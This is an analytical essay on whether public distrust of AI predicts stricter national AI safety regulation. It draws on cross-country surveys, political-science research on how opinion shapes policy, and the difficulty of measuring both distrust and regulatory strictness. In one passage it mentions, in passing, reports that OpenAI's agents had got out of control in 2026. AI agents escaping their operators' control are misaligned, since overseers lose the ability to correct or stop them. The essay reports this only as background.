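# Does national public distrust of AI lead to stricter safety regulation?

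## What the question asks and how it can be tested

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) in very different ways. The European Union has a binding law, the AI Act, that covers AI across most of the economy and lets regulators fine companies that break it. The approach the British government published in 2023 contains no binding requirements. Public opinion varies at least as much. In some countries about half of adults are mainly worried about AI, and in others fewer than one in five are. Commentators often assume that governments will regulate AI most strictly where people distrust it most. If they are right, opinion polls are a good guide to what governments will do about frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time).

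The first comparison most people would try, between public concern about AI and national law, runs against the idea that distrust leads to stricter regulation. In the first half of 2025 the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, asked adults in 25 countries how the growing use of AI in daily life made them feel. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025) reported in *How People Around the World View AI* that 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited, a share that only Italy matched, yet the US had no comprehensive federal AI law. South Koreans were the least worried, at 16%, and South Korea had passed a national framework act on AI.

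Two countries are weak evidence, because choosing others can change the result. Italy seems to support the common view, since Italians were exactly as worried as Americans and live under the AI Act, but Germans live under it too, and only 29% of them were mainly concerned.

### From distrust to enforcement

Ngaire Woods, dean of the Blavatnik School of Government at Oxford, expressed the common view in a July 2026 column for Project Syndicate, "Why Americans are wary of AI": "High levels of distrust tend to generate demands for more restrictive regulation." Woods gave the banks after the 2008 financial crisis as an example. Woods added that distrust in a crisis can end the use of a technology altogether, citing Germany, where public opposition after the Fukushima nuclear accident of March 2011 led the government to close all of the country's nuclear plants.

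This claim is weaker than it first looks, because Woods's sentence is about demands for regulation, not laws. Both examples also involve a trigger event, an accident or scandal that abruptly pushes an issue up the agenda, so we cannot learn from them what distrust would have done without one. Restriction followed in both cases, but the same column reports that the share of Americans who think genetically modified food is safe fell to 27% by 2020, and it names no American restriction that resulted.

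Public distrust of AI can force a company to change what it does only through a series of steps, any of which can fail while the others hold. People who distrust AI have to want the government to regulate it. They have to care about the issue enough, compared with prices or immigration, for it to affect their votes (political scientists call this salience). Politicians then have to take up the issue, a legislature has to pass a law, and a regulator has to enforce it.

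Distrust of AI may not lead people to want regulation, because someone who distrusts AI may distrust the regulator as well. Pew asked in the same 2025 survey whether people trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, and Americans split, with 44% trusting it and 47% not. In 19 of the countries, people who were mainly excited about AI were more likely to trust their country to regulate it than people who were mainly concerned. Greece had the widest gap, 51% against 16%. Greeks who are concerned about AI may well want strict rules, or they may think rules are pointless and want less AI. There is at least direct evidence that distrust leads people to want regulation in the US, where 74% of respondents in a Quinnipiac poll reported by Solis (2026) said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI.

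That 74% doesn't measure how many of them would change their vote over it. In *AI becomes a top global concern*, Zhang and Johnson described a poll by the British firm Public First of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, putting it ahead of immigration and energy security. That is surprisingly high for a new issue, but people can worry about the next five years without voting against somebody over it this autumn.

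Politicians may then hold back from regulating even when voters are worried. *When Americans get nervous about future* (Schnur, May 2026) described populists at the edges of both American parties, Democrat Elizabeth Warren and Republican Ron DeSantis, starting to attack the AI companies, while the rest of both parties moved tentatively for fear of losing the economic benefits. Political spending by AI firms is another possible reason. In *AI and Jobs*, the Substack writer econjared argues that these firms have long been buying political protection against regulation, and that no other advanced economy comes close to the US in buying political influence.

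A bill can also fail after politicians have taken it up. Canada's government introduced its AI and Data Act in 2022, but the bill seems to have stalled for good around the 2025 federal election, according to *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), a taxonomy of AI regulation in five jurisdictions. Canadians were among the more worried publics in Pew's survey, at 45%. Every legislature has bodies or stages that can block a proposal, called veto points, and some have many more than others.

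Adopted rules can also be revoked. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government on the computing power they used in training. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. American opinion hardly changed over this period. Woods cites Pew's finding that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in 2023, and the questionnaire results of Pew Research Center (2026) put the share at 50% in June 2025 and 52% in June 2026. A change in the level of public concern therefore did not cause the reversal in federal policy.

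A government can also make rules without any of the earlier steps. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, can issue binding AI rules quickly under broad existing statutes, and no party there risks losing an election over AI.

Political scientists distinguish two kinds of match between opinion and policy. Responsiveness means that policy differs or changes in the same direction as opinion. Congruence means that policy matches what the majority wants at a given moment. A government that tightens its AI rules a little each time public support for regulation grows is responsive, even if the rules stay far looser than most people would like. A government's rules can also be congruent by coincidence, because its civil servants wanted the same thing as the majority.

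### Distrust of what?

Pollsters ask several different questions about AI, and newspapers tend to report them all as distrust. But the attitudes these questions measure would each affect policy differently.

Public distrust of AI, in the strict sense, is the share of people who say they do not trust AI systems or the companies that make them. Someone who thinks an AI company is reckless has more reason to want a law than someone who distrusts a chatbot's answers and can stop using it. Gallup (2026) found that Americans were less likely than in past years to trust businesses to use AI responsibly, and that the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to 39% in a year. People may trust the makers of AI even less than AI itself, as Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) suggests.

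Public concern is the share of people who say AI worries them more than it excites them. Pew measures this, and most international comparisons rely on it. Pew also offers a middle answer, "equally concerned and excited". In South Korea, only 16% were mainly concerned, the lowest share in the table, but 61% chose the middle answer and 22% were mainly excited, so the low figure reflects mixed feelings more than enthusiasm. Support for regulation is the share who say the government should regulate AI, or regulate it more strictly. Trust in government to regulate AI is separate from both. In Australia, 49% were mainly concerned, nearly the same share as in the United States, but 65% trusted their country to regulate AI. In Japan, only 28% were mainly concerned, and only 41% trusted their country to regulate it.

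Answers to different questions about AI can all be negative and still differ a good deal within one American sample. In the Quinnipiac poll, 80% were concerned about AI, 76% thought businesses were not transparent enough about it, and 21% trusted AI-generated information most or almost all of the time.

How countries rank on distrust of AI depends on the survey question. When Pew surveyed 37 countries in 2026, 76% of South Koreans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their country over the next 20 years. That tied them with Australians for first place, ahead of Americans at 71% (TechSpot, 2026, *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market*). In the same survey, only Israel had more people who were mainly excited about AI than mainly concerned. Gallup also polled 37 countries in 2026 and found more adults with positive feelings about AI than negative ones in 34 of them (Chalfant,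 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Western countries still stood out for worry in that poll (Diego-Rosell, 2026, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*). Anyone who claims that distrustful countries regulate more should therefore specify which question they used to measure distrust.

### What counts as strict

Regulatory stringency is no easier to measure than public distrust. It covers how much a rule demands of AI developers or users, how binding it is, and how fully the authorities enforce it. A country's rules can demand a lot without being binding or well enforced.

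*Comparing Apples to Oranges* separates soft law (voluntary guidelines, national strategies, international declarations) from hard law, which is binding and carries penalties. Governments call both "regulation", and the paper warns that citizens may think soft law protects them when it does not. It lists eleven things to compare in hard law, including whether the law has passed, who checks compliance and how (regular reporting, outside audits, a new agency or an existing one), and what action the agency can take against an offender, such as a fine, a criminal charge or an order to halt a system.

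Even that covers mostly stringency on paper. The researchers had trouble finding out how much governments budgeted for enforcement, because the laws do not state it. In Brazil, where the Senate had passed a bill that the lower house was still debating, they could not tell whether the enforcement authority would have any power to punish. Critics of the EU AI Act complain that member states interpret it differently and have unequal capacity to enforce it.

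Safety regulation means rules that aim to prevent serious harm from AI systems, but many "AI laws" exist to promote the industry or cover one narrow use. The full English name of South Korea's statute, the Act on the Development of AI and Establishment of Trust, reflects a mix of aims. Chinese rules on generative AI are demanding, with security assessments before release, but they concentrate on national security and control of online information. A simple count of AI laws includes all of these, so it provides little evidence about whether distrust leads to safety regulation in particular.

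### Why a correlation would not settle it

Researchers who had good measures of public distrust and the strictness of regulation would usually summarize how the two are related across countries with a correlation. This is a number between −1 and 1 that is positive when two things rise together, negative when one falls as the other rises, and near zero when they have no straight-line relation. For example, Poushter and colleagues report a very strong correlation of 0.81 across the 25 countries between national income per head and the share of people who have heard a lot about AI.

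That correlation could be misleading because income is a likely confounder, a factor that affects both opinion and policy. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026), Pew's report on the 2026 survey, finds that concern about AI is especially widespread in high-income countries. The Public First poll also found the most pessimism in advanced economies, according to GZERO Media (2026). Moira Fagan of Pew says that people in richer countries have heard more about AI, and that those who have heard more are more likely to expect it to destroy jobs, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026). Rich countries also tend to have experienced regulators and existing digital laws to build on. They could therefore end up both more worried and more heavily regulated without the worry having caused any of the regulation.

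(Nor do patterns between countries have to hold between people. In 2025, South Koreans who had heard a lot about AI were about twice as likely to be mainly excited as those who had heard a little, 39% against 19%.)

Confounders can hide a real link between distrust and regulation as easily as they can create a false one. The US, for example, is home to most of the leading AI companies. That may be partly why Americans worry about AI, since they hear about it constantly, but it also gives the country an unusually strong lobby against regulation.

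Reverse causation is also possible, because regulation, or the expectation of it, may make people less worried about AI. econjared argues that people worry less about a new technology when they believe their government will protect their jobs from the worst of it, and that American workers "operate without a net". Woods's column makes a similar argument. In the Edelman Trust Barometer, an annual survey, at least half of South Koreans, Indians, Nigerians and Swedes said they trust their government to do what is right, against 39% of Americans. Promoting AI may also reduce worry. Experts who spoke to the Christian Science Monitor partly attributed American scepticism to the lack of a clear public vision of what AI is for, which they thought China, Japan and India had, according to Maxwell School's *Zhang Quoted in Christian Science Monitor Article on Americans’ Skepticism of AI* (2026).

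If this kind of reassurance is strong, countries with strict rules will have relaxed publics, and distrust will correlate with less regulation even if it pushes governments to regulate. South Korea could be an example, although its act was so new when Pew did its 2025 survey that it can hardly have reassured anyone. General confidence in the state is a more plausible explanation for the South Korean public's relaxed attitude.

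Knowing the order of events helps to test whether distrust leads to regulation, but polls can go out of date. Horváth (2026), in *Nálunk is nőtt az AI miatt aggódók aránya*, an article on the Hungarian news site 444, points out that Pew's 2026 interviews ended in mid-May, before the public learned that OpenAI's agents had got out of control. Horváth thinks worry has become more prominent in public debate since then. Comparing opinions from that spring with laws from the autumn would miss any such change.

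The last problem is that there are not many countries. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five steps from distrust to enforcement has a strong correlation of 0.7, and that each stage depends only on the one before. The correlation between distrust and enforcement would then be 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 0.17. With 25 countries, a correlation ordinarily has to reach about 0.4 to be statistically significant. Nine of Pew's 25 countries are EU members and share one AI Act, so there are really closer to 17 cases, and the threshold is nearer 0.5. A good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.17 would require about 270 countries, more than exist. We should therefore expect a scatter plot with no visible pattern whether distrust has a modest effect or none.

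### What other evidence can add

General research on opinion and policy avoids the problem of small samples by pooling hundreds of issues or many years of data. It can give a base rate for how often governments do what the public wants, but it can't show whether AI is a typical issue. There are reasons to doubt that it is, since the subject is new, technical and important to some very rich companies.

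Comparing US states holds constant much that varies between countries, including the federal constitution, the national news and, roughly, the level of income. Fifty states also make a larger sample than 17 countries. But states copy each other's bills, and Congress can override what they pass, so a pattern among states may not carry over to national law on frontier AI.

Of these methods, only survey experiments deal with confounding by design. Researchers show randomly chosen respondents different information, say about an AI accident, and compare their answers. Because assignment is random, a difference between large enough groups can be attributed to the information. But these experiments can test only the first steps, from distrust to support for regulation and perhaps to a stated intention to vote, and not whether legislatures respond.

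The histories of genetically modified food and nuclear power cover the whole period from early public unease to enforcement decades later, and they include countries where the public felt much the same but governments acted differently. However, there are only a few such histories, and people remember technologies that met fierce resistance better than those that met little, so the sample is biased towards the common claim that distrust leads to stricter regulation.

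For AI itself, the closest evidence is the record of how particular governments made or failed to make their laws, including who drafted the bill, what they were reacting to, and where it stalled if it did not pass. These histories are the best way to find out which step failed in a given country. But ministers like to say they acted because the public was worried, whether or not that is true, and we cannot learn from a single law's history what would have happened if the public had been calmer.

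## What political science finds about governments and public opinion

Political scientists have compared polls with policy on hundreds of issues, most of them American. When opinion shifts, policy usually moves in the same direction, but a majority that wants a particular law gets it only about half the time. If AI is a typical issue, polls are a better guide to the direction of its regulation than to whether any one bill will pass.

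### When opinion moves

Page and Shapiro (1983), in *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy*, compared American polls and policies from 1935 to 1979 and found that policy often changed in the same direction as opinion, especially when the change in opinion was large and lasting and the issue was salient. They also concluded that opinion affected policy more than policy affected opinion, but cautioned against assuming that American government is responsive across the board. Later writers, including Persano in *The Determinants of Policy Representation* (2025), usually say that policy moved with opinion in two-thirds of cases. That share excludes the cases in which policy did not change, about a third of the total. Someone forecasting an AI law needs to include them, because most proposals for new laws are never enacted.

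Paul Burstein's *The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy* (2003) reviewed the studies published in major journals and coded their findings. Opinion had an effect in about three-quarters of the estimates. The effect was larger on salient issues and stayed strong when researchers took account of parties, interest groups and elites. But Burstein doubted that the results generalised far, because researchers mostly study issues that many people already care about, where governments have most reason to listen.

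For Europe, the closest thing to a test of the claim about AI is Rasmussen, Reher and Toshkov's *The Opinion–Policy Nexus in Europe and the Role of Political Institutions* (2019). It compares public support for a range of specific policies with the law in 31 European democracies, and finds a strong positive relationship. Like the claim about AI, it compares countries at one point in time, so it gives some support to the expectation that more worried countries will regulate AI more. But the result is an average over many issues, and AI may not be a typical one.

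*Government responsiveness in the European Union* (Hagemann, Hobolt and Wratil, 2017) found that governments also respond to their voters when they legislate together in Brussels. It analysed all the legislative decisions that the Council of the EU, where member states' ministers vote, had adopted since 1999. Governments were more likely to oppose proposals that extended the EU's authority when their own electorates were sceptical of the EU, and the link was stronger where European integration was a prominent issue in domestic party politics.

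It is hard to say what this implies for AI. The opinion studied was about the EU, so a public that distrusts both AI and the EU could push its government either way on an EU law about AI. The data also cover only laws that the Council adopted, so every government that voted no was outvoted. By voting no, these governments showed voters at home that they had listened, but the laws applied there anyway, much as the EU often approved genetically modified crops that several governments had voted against.

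### Why majorities often lose

In *The Democratic Deficit in the States*, Lax and Phillips (2012) used national surveys to estimate support in each US state for 39 policies in eight areas, including abortion, law enforcement, health care and education. They compared these estimates with state policy and found that policy was highly responsive to opinion but matched the majority's wishes only half the time.

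A hypothetical example shows how both can be true. Suppose public support for a rule in ten states is 51%, 53%, 55% and so on up to 69%, and a state adopts the rule only when support reaches 65%. Opinion then perfectly predicts which states have the rule, but only three of the ten majorities get it. AI regulation in the US may well be similar. If nearly three in four Americans say the government is doing too little, as a Quinnipiac poll found, then almost every proposal to regulate AI will start out with majority support, and we can't use that support to predict which proposals will pass.

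Matsusaka (2010) studied 10 high-profile issues across the 50 states and found that states had chosen the majority's policy 59% of the time, only 9 percentage points more than random choice would have produced. Individual legislators do somewhat better, voting with majority opinion 66% of the time (Matsusaka 2025). This suggests that some of the mismatch arises between legislators' votes and the final law. A follow-up to Lax and Phillips, *Democratic deficit on salient issues* (2018), confirmed the deficit with newer data but found some improvement on seven salient health and immigration issues. States were more likely to bring a policy into line with opinion when the majority was larger.

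In the US Congress, popular bills fail more often in the Senate than in the House of Representatives. Between 2006 and 2022, the Cooperative Election Study surveyed tens of thousands of Americans each year about 103 major bills and other decisions before Congress, and Congress did what the majority wanted on 55% of them. Of the popular bills that needed both chambers' approval, the House passed 87% and the Senate 54%. Most of the popular bills that failed in the Senate never came to a vote there, since it usually takes 60 of the 100 senators to end debate.

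Major bills with majority support were only modestly more likely to pass. Based on the same figures, about 54% of the popular proposals passed, compared with about 40% of the unpopular ones, a gap of about 14 percentage points. All of these bills had already received serious attention in Washington, which most AI bills never do. Public opinion may not explain the whole gap, because party leaders prefer to bring up bills they expect to be popular.

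### How the answer depends on the measure

How closely researchers find that policy matches public opinion depends on what they compare. Gilens's *Public Opinion and Democratic Responsiveness* reviews the main approaches. Studies that compare a district's opinions with its representative's votes find strong correlations. Studies that compare the public's general preference for more or less government with the overall direction of policy find what Erikson, MacKuen and Stimson called "nearly a one-to-one translation of preferences into policy". Studies of specific policies find a much more modest match. Since a law on frontier AI is a specific policy, the modest match is the better starting assumption.

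Even that figure depends on which questions pollsters choose to ask. Alan Monroe found that American policy agreed with majority opinion on 63% of questions in 1960–79 and on 55% in 1981–93. Gilens continued the series with 754 questions from 1992 to 1998 and got 49%. The decline remained when Gilens adjusted for the mix of policy areas, but it may not mean that government became less democratic. Monroe's first period had about 16 questions a year and Gilens's had about 108, so pollsters may have been asking about more obscure matters, on which governments pay less attention to the public.

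The findings also depend on how researchers code policy change. Gilens counted a policy as changed only if at least 80% of the change described in the poll question happened within four years of the poll. Under that rule, an AI law that delivered three-quarters of what people had asked for would count as a failure to respond. There may be no better rule available, but heavily lobbied laws tend to deliver only part of what people asked for.

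A deeper criticism is that most polls don't reveal how much of a policy people want. According to an LSE commentary, only a tiny fraction of research tries to compare the public's preferences directly with policy decisions, and Lax and Phillips is a welcome exception. Someone who supports testing AI models before release might want a ban, or might want something much weaker but prefer testing to nothing. Wording can also change the answers a good deal. Americans, for example, have long told pollsters that the government spends too much on "welfare" and too little on helping the poor.

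Gilens notes that opinion and policy could come to agree because politicians follow the public, because the public follows politicians, or because both react to the same events. These explanations are hard to tell apart for AI, because most people know about frontier AI mainly from what companies, politicians and journalists tell them, and an accident would alarm legislators and voters at about the same time.

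### The thermostat model

In the 1990s, the political scientist Christopher Wlezien developed a model that compares the public to a thermostat and policymakers to a furnace. When policy falls short of what the public wants, the public calls for more, and policymakers respond by doing more. As policy approaches what the public wants, those calls fade. The model implies that if people want stricter AI rules and get them, their demand for further tightening should fall.

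The model can be written as one line:

R = P* − P

Here P* is the level of policy the public prefers, P is the current level, and R, the relative preference, is how much more (or, if negative, less) the public wants. Pollsters measure R when they ask whether the government should do more or less about something, but they hardly ever measure P*.

In a hypothetical example, two countries' AI rules are scored for strictness from 0 to 100. People in country A want rules at 70 and have rules at 60, so R, the gap between the two, is 10. People in country B want 50 and have 20, so R is 30. A poll asking whether the government should do more about AI will find more demand in B, although people in A prefer stricter rules than people in B do and already live under stricter ones. A researcher comparing these polls with these laws would find that public demand for regulation goes with weak regulation.

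Suppose an AI accident raises the level people in B want from 50 to 65, so R rises to 45. Parliament then passes a law that lifts the actual level from 20 to 55, and R falls to 10. People in B still want stricter rules than they did before the accident, but pollsters will find much less demand for government action.

In *Degrees of Democracy*, Soroka and Wlezien tested the model on 19 policy domains in all, in the United States, Britain and Canada, the three countries with long enough series of both polls and spending data. They found strong evidence that people adjust their demand for "more" or "less" as policy changes, and that policymakers respond to changes in that demand. Both effects varied with how salient the domain was and how institutions divide power.

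They measured policy by budgets, though, and a safety rule for AI developers barely appears in a budget. The model also works only if the public notices, at least roughly, what the government has done. People have some idea whether defence spending is going up, but far fewer could say whether their country requires AI companies to report dangerous incidents. If people don't notice a new rule, their demand for more rules won't fall.

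If the model holds for AI, Quinnipiac's 74% is a measure of R. With so few federal rules in force, a large majority would say the government was doing too little even if most people wanted only light regulation. Demand for rules should also have risen after President Trump revoked Biden's executive order, if people noticed. The flat trend in Pew's concern question can't test this because the question asks about feelings, not rules.

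The model also gives AI companies a reason to support a modest federal law. Such a law might relieve much of the pressure on Congress for some years, as long as no accident raised P*.

### Whose opinion counts

The studies discussed so far treat the public as a single body. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared the influence of different groups. They used the preferences of people with average incomes, the preferences of people at the 90th percentile of income, and the positions of major interest groups to predict which of 1,779 policy changes proposed from 1981 to 2002 the government adopted. When they put all of these in one statistical model, affluent people and organised groups, especially business groups, had substantial influence, while average citizens had almost none. A change that 80% of the public favoured happened only about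 43% of the time.

The critics' main objection was that rich and average Americans mostly want the same things, which makes it hard to separate their influence statistically. Gilens had already met this problem in the earlier paper, where the preferences of people near the bottom and top of the income scale had a correlation of 0.84 across the 754 questions. When he put both groups' preferences into the same model, the results implied that the poor's support for a policy made it less likely to happen. Gilens found that implausible and suspected that errors in measuring the two groups' opinions were correlated. Omar Bashir (2015) argued that the 2014 method would tend to underestimate average citizens' influence even if it were substantial.

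Branham, Soroka and Wlezien reanalyzed the same data in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017). The middle class and the rich agreed on about nine in ten of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. That split hardly suggests an oligarchy, but counting wins does not measure influence, because people who oppose a change also win when the government does nothing. Some years earlier, in *On the Limits to Inequality in Representation*, Soroka and Wlezien had argued more generally that there is little room for unequal representation where different groups want much the same things.

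This dispute is mostly about rich and average citizens. The finding about interest groups is more reliable, because their positions correlated little with what average citizens wanted, which makes the two easier to separate. It also matters more for AI, because the companies the rules would bind are rich and well organised and have a lot at stake in the details.

### Quiet politics

Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) explains how business influences policy, mainly through the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Few voters care about takeover rules, so politicians gain little by learning about them. Managers care a great deal and know the subject, and legislators, officials and journalists defer to their expertise. The managers usually got the rules they wanted, whichever parties were in power. They had a harder time on executive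 pay, because newspapers and voters took an interest and politicians saw something to gain from opposing them.

On this account, organised business has an advantage when the public pays little attention to an issue, and that advantage shrinks as attention grows. Some AI issues, such as job losses and harm to children, already get public attention and are easy for politicians to talk about. But the strength of a frontier AI law depends on questions such as how much computing power brings a model under the law, which tests its developer must run, and who checks the results. Few voters will ever have an opinion about these questions, and the companies have engineers who understand them.

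Public and media attention also tends to fall once a law has passed, when the regulator works out with companies what the law means in practice. Most research on responsiveness stops at the passing of the law, so we know much less about whether enforcement follows opinion.

Persano's study, an undergraduate thesis at UCLA, is some evidence against the idea that the public loses on issues that get little attention. It compared opinion and policy on eight issues in the US states between 2018 and 2022. As expected, policy was most responsive on prominent moral issues such as abortion and gun control. But it matched the majority more often on several issues that Persano classed as technical and low in salience, including Medicaid expansion (wider public health insurance for people on low incomes) and renewable energy mandates. Eight issues are too few to settle much, and Medicaid expansion was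 fairly well known. Hospitals also lobbied for it, and Culpepper's argument gives no reason to expect the majority to lose when organised business is on its side.

### When opinion matters most, and what to expect for AI

Salience is the best-supported condition for public influence on policy. Page and Shapiro, Monroe, Burstein, and Hagemann and colleagues all found a closer link between opinion and policy on issues that mattered more to people. Salience first draws lawmakers' attention. According to *Who Leads?*, a study of legislators and the public on social media, earlier research on subjects such as health and foreign trade found that the share of congressional hearings on a subject rises and falls closely with how much the public thinks it matters. But hearings take little effort, and Congress can hold many on a subject without passing a law.

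Public opinion also has more influence when the options are clear. Voters can tell whether a state has banned abortion, and they know which side they are on. "Regulate AI" is too vague for a legislature to vote on, and people who agree on the slogan may disagree about every actual bill. We should therefore expect governments to respond first on the parts of AI that are easy to picture, such as fake sexual images or chatbots that harm children, and to regulate the safety of frontier models later, if at all.

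For electoral competition to influence policy, voters need a party they can switch to. Worried voters can punish a party if its rival takes the opposite side on AI, but they have no alternative if both are hesitant, as Schnur describes the American parties. Competition could also make a party act before it loses any votes, because it fears that its rival will act first. The studies here provide less evidence about competition than about salience, so a forecaster should give competition less weight.

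The evidence on whether veto points make governments less responsive to public opinion is mixed. The Senate's record suggests that they stop popular laws, even when voters in both parties agree. Of the popular bills on which Democratic and Republican voters largely agreed, 44% failed. But Soroka and Wlezien found that the United States, with its separate president and Congress, adjusted spending to opinion more reliably than Britain or Canada, where one party usually controls both government and parliament. Rasmussen, Reher and Toshkov found little evidence that institutions made a difference in Europe.

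This is probably because budgets have to pass every year, so a president and a Congress that check each other can correct each other's mistakes. A new AI law does not have to pass, and when the branches disagree, no law passes. The Senate's record is therefore the better guide for AI safety. Strong American concern should appear in hearings, speeches and state bills well before it appears in a federal statute.

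In parliamentary countries, a government with a secure majority can pass an AI law quickly, whether or not the public demands one. Public distrust should therefore predict which of these countries have AI laws less well than it predicts how their governments react when an accident makes AI an election issue.

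## What cross-country surveys measure when they ask about AI

Testing whether distrustful countries regulate AI more strictly requires a measure of each country's distrust. Many international surveys cover AI, but few measure distrust in the strict sense, and almost none ask about frontier AI. They mostly ask whether AI makes people worried or excited, whether it will destroy jobs, and which governments people trust to regulate it. The same country can rank near the top on one of these questions and near the bottom on another.

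### The main surveys

Pew has run two large surveys. For the first, Poushter and colleagues interviewed 28,333 adults in 24 countries in early 2025, and two separate samples of Americans. Lippert reported the second in September 2026. It covered 37 countries and, according to The News International, more than 50,000 people. Both surveys asked how the growing use of AI in daily life makes people feel. The second also asked whether AI will lead to more or fewer jobs over the next 20 years, which Pew had previously asked only in the US. Gallup published a 37-country poll within a week of Pew's 2026 report, and Diego-Rosell reported that AI use and trust in AI varied widely.

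The International Social Survey Programme (ISSP) is a long-running collaboration of research institutes that ask people in their countries the same questions. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) reported the answers from 29 countries to three questions: how worried people are that AI and other machines will take over many human jobs within ten years, how comfortable they would be riding in a driverless car, and how comfortable they would be having a robot operate on them.

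Only one of these large surveys focuses on trust. In late 2024 and early 2025, researchers at the University of Melbourne, working with the accounting firm KPMG, asked more than 48,000 people in 47 countries how willing they were to trust AI systems. The polling company Ipsos runs an annual AI Monitor, which covered 32 countries in its latest edition (Ipsos, 2026). It asks people separately whether AI products make them nervous and whether AI products excite them, so the same person can say yes to both. The Public First poll that Zhang and Johnson described covered only 15 countries.

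| Survey | Interviews | Countries | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew 2025 (Poushter and colleagues) | January to June 2025 | 25 | In the median country, 34% mainly concerned, 42% equally concerned and excited, 16% mainly excited |
| Pew 2026 (TechSpot) | February to June 2026 | 37 | In the median country, 37% mainly concerned; 46% expect fewer jobs, 9% more jobs, 25% not sure |
| Gallup (Chalfant) | Report of September 2026 | 37 | Positive feelings more common than negative ones in 34 countries |
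| ISSP (Bautista and colleagues) | Late 2022 to early 2026 | 29 | About 60% worried about jobs, 57% uncomfortable in a driverless car, about half uncomfortable with robotic surgery |
| KPMG and University of Melbourne | November 2024 to January 2025 | 47 | 46% willing to trust AI systems; 70% think AI needs regulation |
| Ipsos AI Monitor (Ipsos) | 2026 | 32 | Younger people more nervous and less excited; 62% of workers say AI saved them time |
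| Public First (Zhang and Johnson) | 2026 | 15 | Just over a third rank AI development among their top concerns |

(The median country is the one in the middle when all the countries are lined up from highest to lowest.)

### How the question changes the ranking

Australia, South Korea and the United States were in both Pew surveys. The table below shows where each country ranks on four questions, counting from the most negative public. The first three rankings cover the 25 countries surveyed in 2025, and the last covers the 37 surveyed in 2026.

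| Question | United States | Australia | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly concerned about AI | 50% (joint 1st) | 49% (3rd) | 16% (25th) |
| Mainly concerned, or equally concerned and excited | 88% (2nd) | 87% (joint 3rd) | 77% (joint 17th) |
| Trust own country to regulate AI (least trusting first) | 44% (6th) | 65% (20th) | 55% (joint 12th) |
| Expect fewer jobs | 71% (3rd) | 76% (joint 1st) | 76% (joint 1st) |

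The first two rows use the same answers to one survey question. South Korea ranks last in the share of people who are mainly concerned, but in the lower middle when the count includes people who are equally concerned and excited. The broader count also puts Canada ahead of the United States, 90% to 88%. Both counts are valid, so researchers have to decide whether to treat mixed feelings as worry.

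Pew's middle answer may also explain why Gallup found so much more optimism in 2026 than Pew did. Pew's median figures for 2025 were 34% concerned, 42% in the middle and 16% excited. If a differently worded question led three-quarters of the middle group to call their feelings positive and the rest to call them negative, positive feelings would lead by about three points without any change in public opinion.

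Some people surveyed have no opinion about AI. In India, only 19% told Pew in 2025 that they were mainly concerned, but about a quarter gave no answer, compared with about 2% of Americans. Among Indians who did answer, 26% were mainly concerned. Fewer than half of Indians had heard even a little about AI, so part of the low concern comes from unfamiliarity, and concern could rise as people hear more.

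The difference between the surveys is even clearer in the Philippines. Roughly 82% of people there were worried about jobs, the highest share in the ISSP study. In Pew's 2026 survey, according to TechSpot, more Filipinos chose "not sure" than said AI would mean fewer jobs. The ISSP asked about worry and Pew asked for a prediction, and people can reasonably worry about something without knowing whether it will happen. The ISSP also asked about machines and computer programs as well as AI, and about the next ten years, while Pew asked about the next twenty.

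People's feelings also depend on what the AI is doing. Americans were more worried than the ISSP average about jobs (68%) and less comfortable with driverless cars, but close to the average on robotic surgery. Japanese and South Korean respondents were more comfortable than most with both the cars and the surgery. Bautista and colleagues conclude that people react to particular uses of AI, and that a question about AI in general can miss much of what they think.

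The kind of worry matters for forecasting, because different worries lead to demands for different laws. Someone who fears losing a job to AI may want retraining, unemployment insurance or a tax on automation, and may not care whether a company tests its models for dangerous abilities before release. Public First's poll came closer to measuring the fears that would support safety regulation. Zhang and Johnson report that loss of human control over advanced AI and misuse by bad actors were among the most common concerns in that poll, alongside jobs, and that many respondents described AI "taking control" as a major source of anxiety. Those answers are a more useful rough guide to demand for frontier AI rules than a national score for excitement.

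Data on trust in the companies that develop AI would be even more useful, because a frontier AI law would bind those companies. There is little evidence on how this trust varies between countries. When the Melbourne researchers asked which institutions people trusted to develop and use AI, people had more confidence in universities and healthcare institutions than in governments or commercial companies.

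### Whom people trust to regulate AI

In the median country of Pew's 2025 survey, 55% of adults had at least some trust in their own country to regulate AI effectively, and 32% had little or none. The share with at least some trust ranged from 22% in Greece to 89% in India, where 71% had "a lot" of trust. Because most Indian respondents had heard nothing about AI or gave no answer when asked, many were probably expressing confidence in their government in general.

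Countries with more worried publics tend to trust their governments less to regulate AI. Across Pew's 25 countries, the correlation between the share who were mainly concerned about AI and the share who trusted their own country to regulate it is about −0.5. This depends heavily on two extreme cases, India and Greece. Without them, the correlation weakens to about −0.35, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with 23 countries. If the link is real, distrust of AI and distrust of its regulator go together between countries as well as within them.

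Trust in a government as a regulator also depends on who is in office. In March 2025, two months after President Trump returned to office, 54% of Republicans and Republican leaners trusted the US to regulate AI, compared with 36% of Democrats and Democratic leaners. In most of the countries surveyed, supporters of the governing party were more trusting than others. The national figure can therefore stay the same after an election even if trust rises among one party's supporters and falls among the other's.

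Survey results also depend on wording. When Ipsos asked people in 2025 whether they trusted their government to regulate AI "responsibly", about 31% of Americans agreed, the lowest share of any country surveyed. Pew asked about regulating AI "effectively", and 44% of Americans expressed trust, a higher share than in five other countries. Part of the difference comes from the countries and samples involved, but a person could easily think the government capable of regulating AI and doubt that it would do so responsibly.

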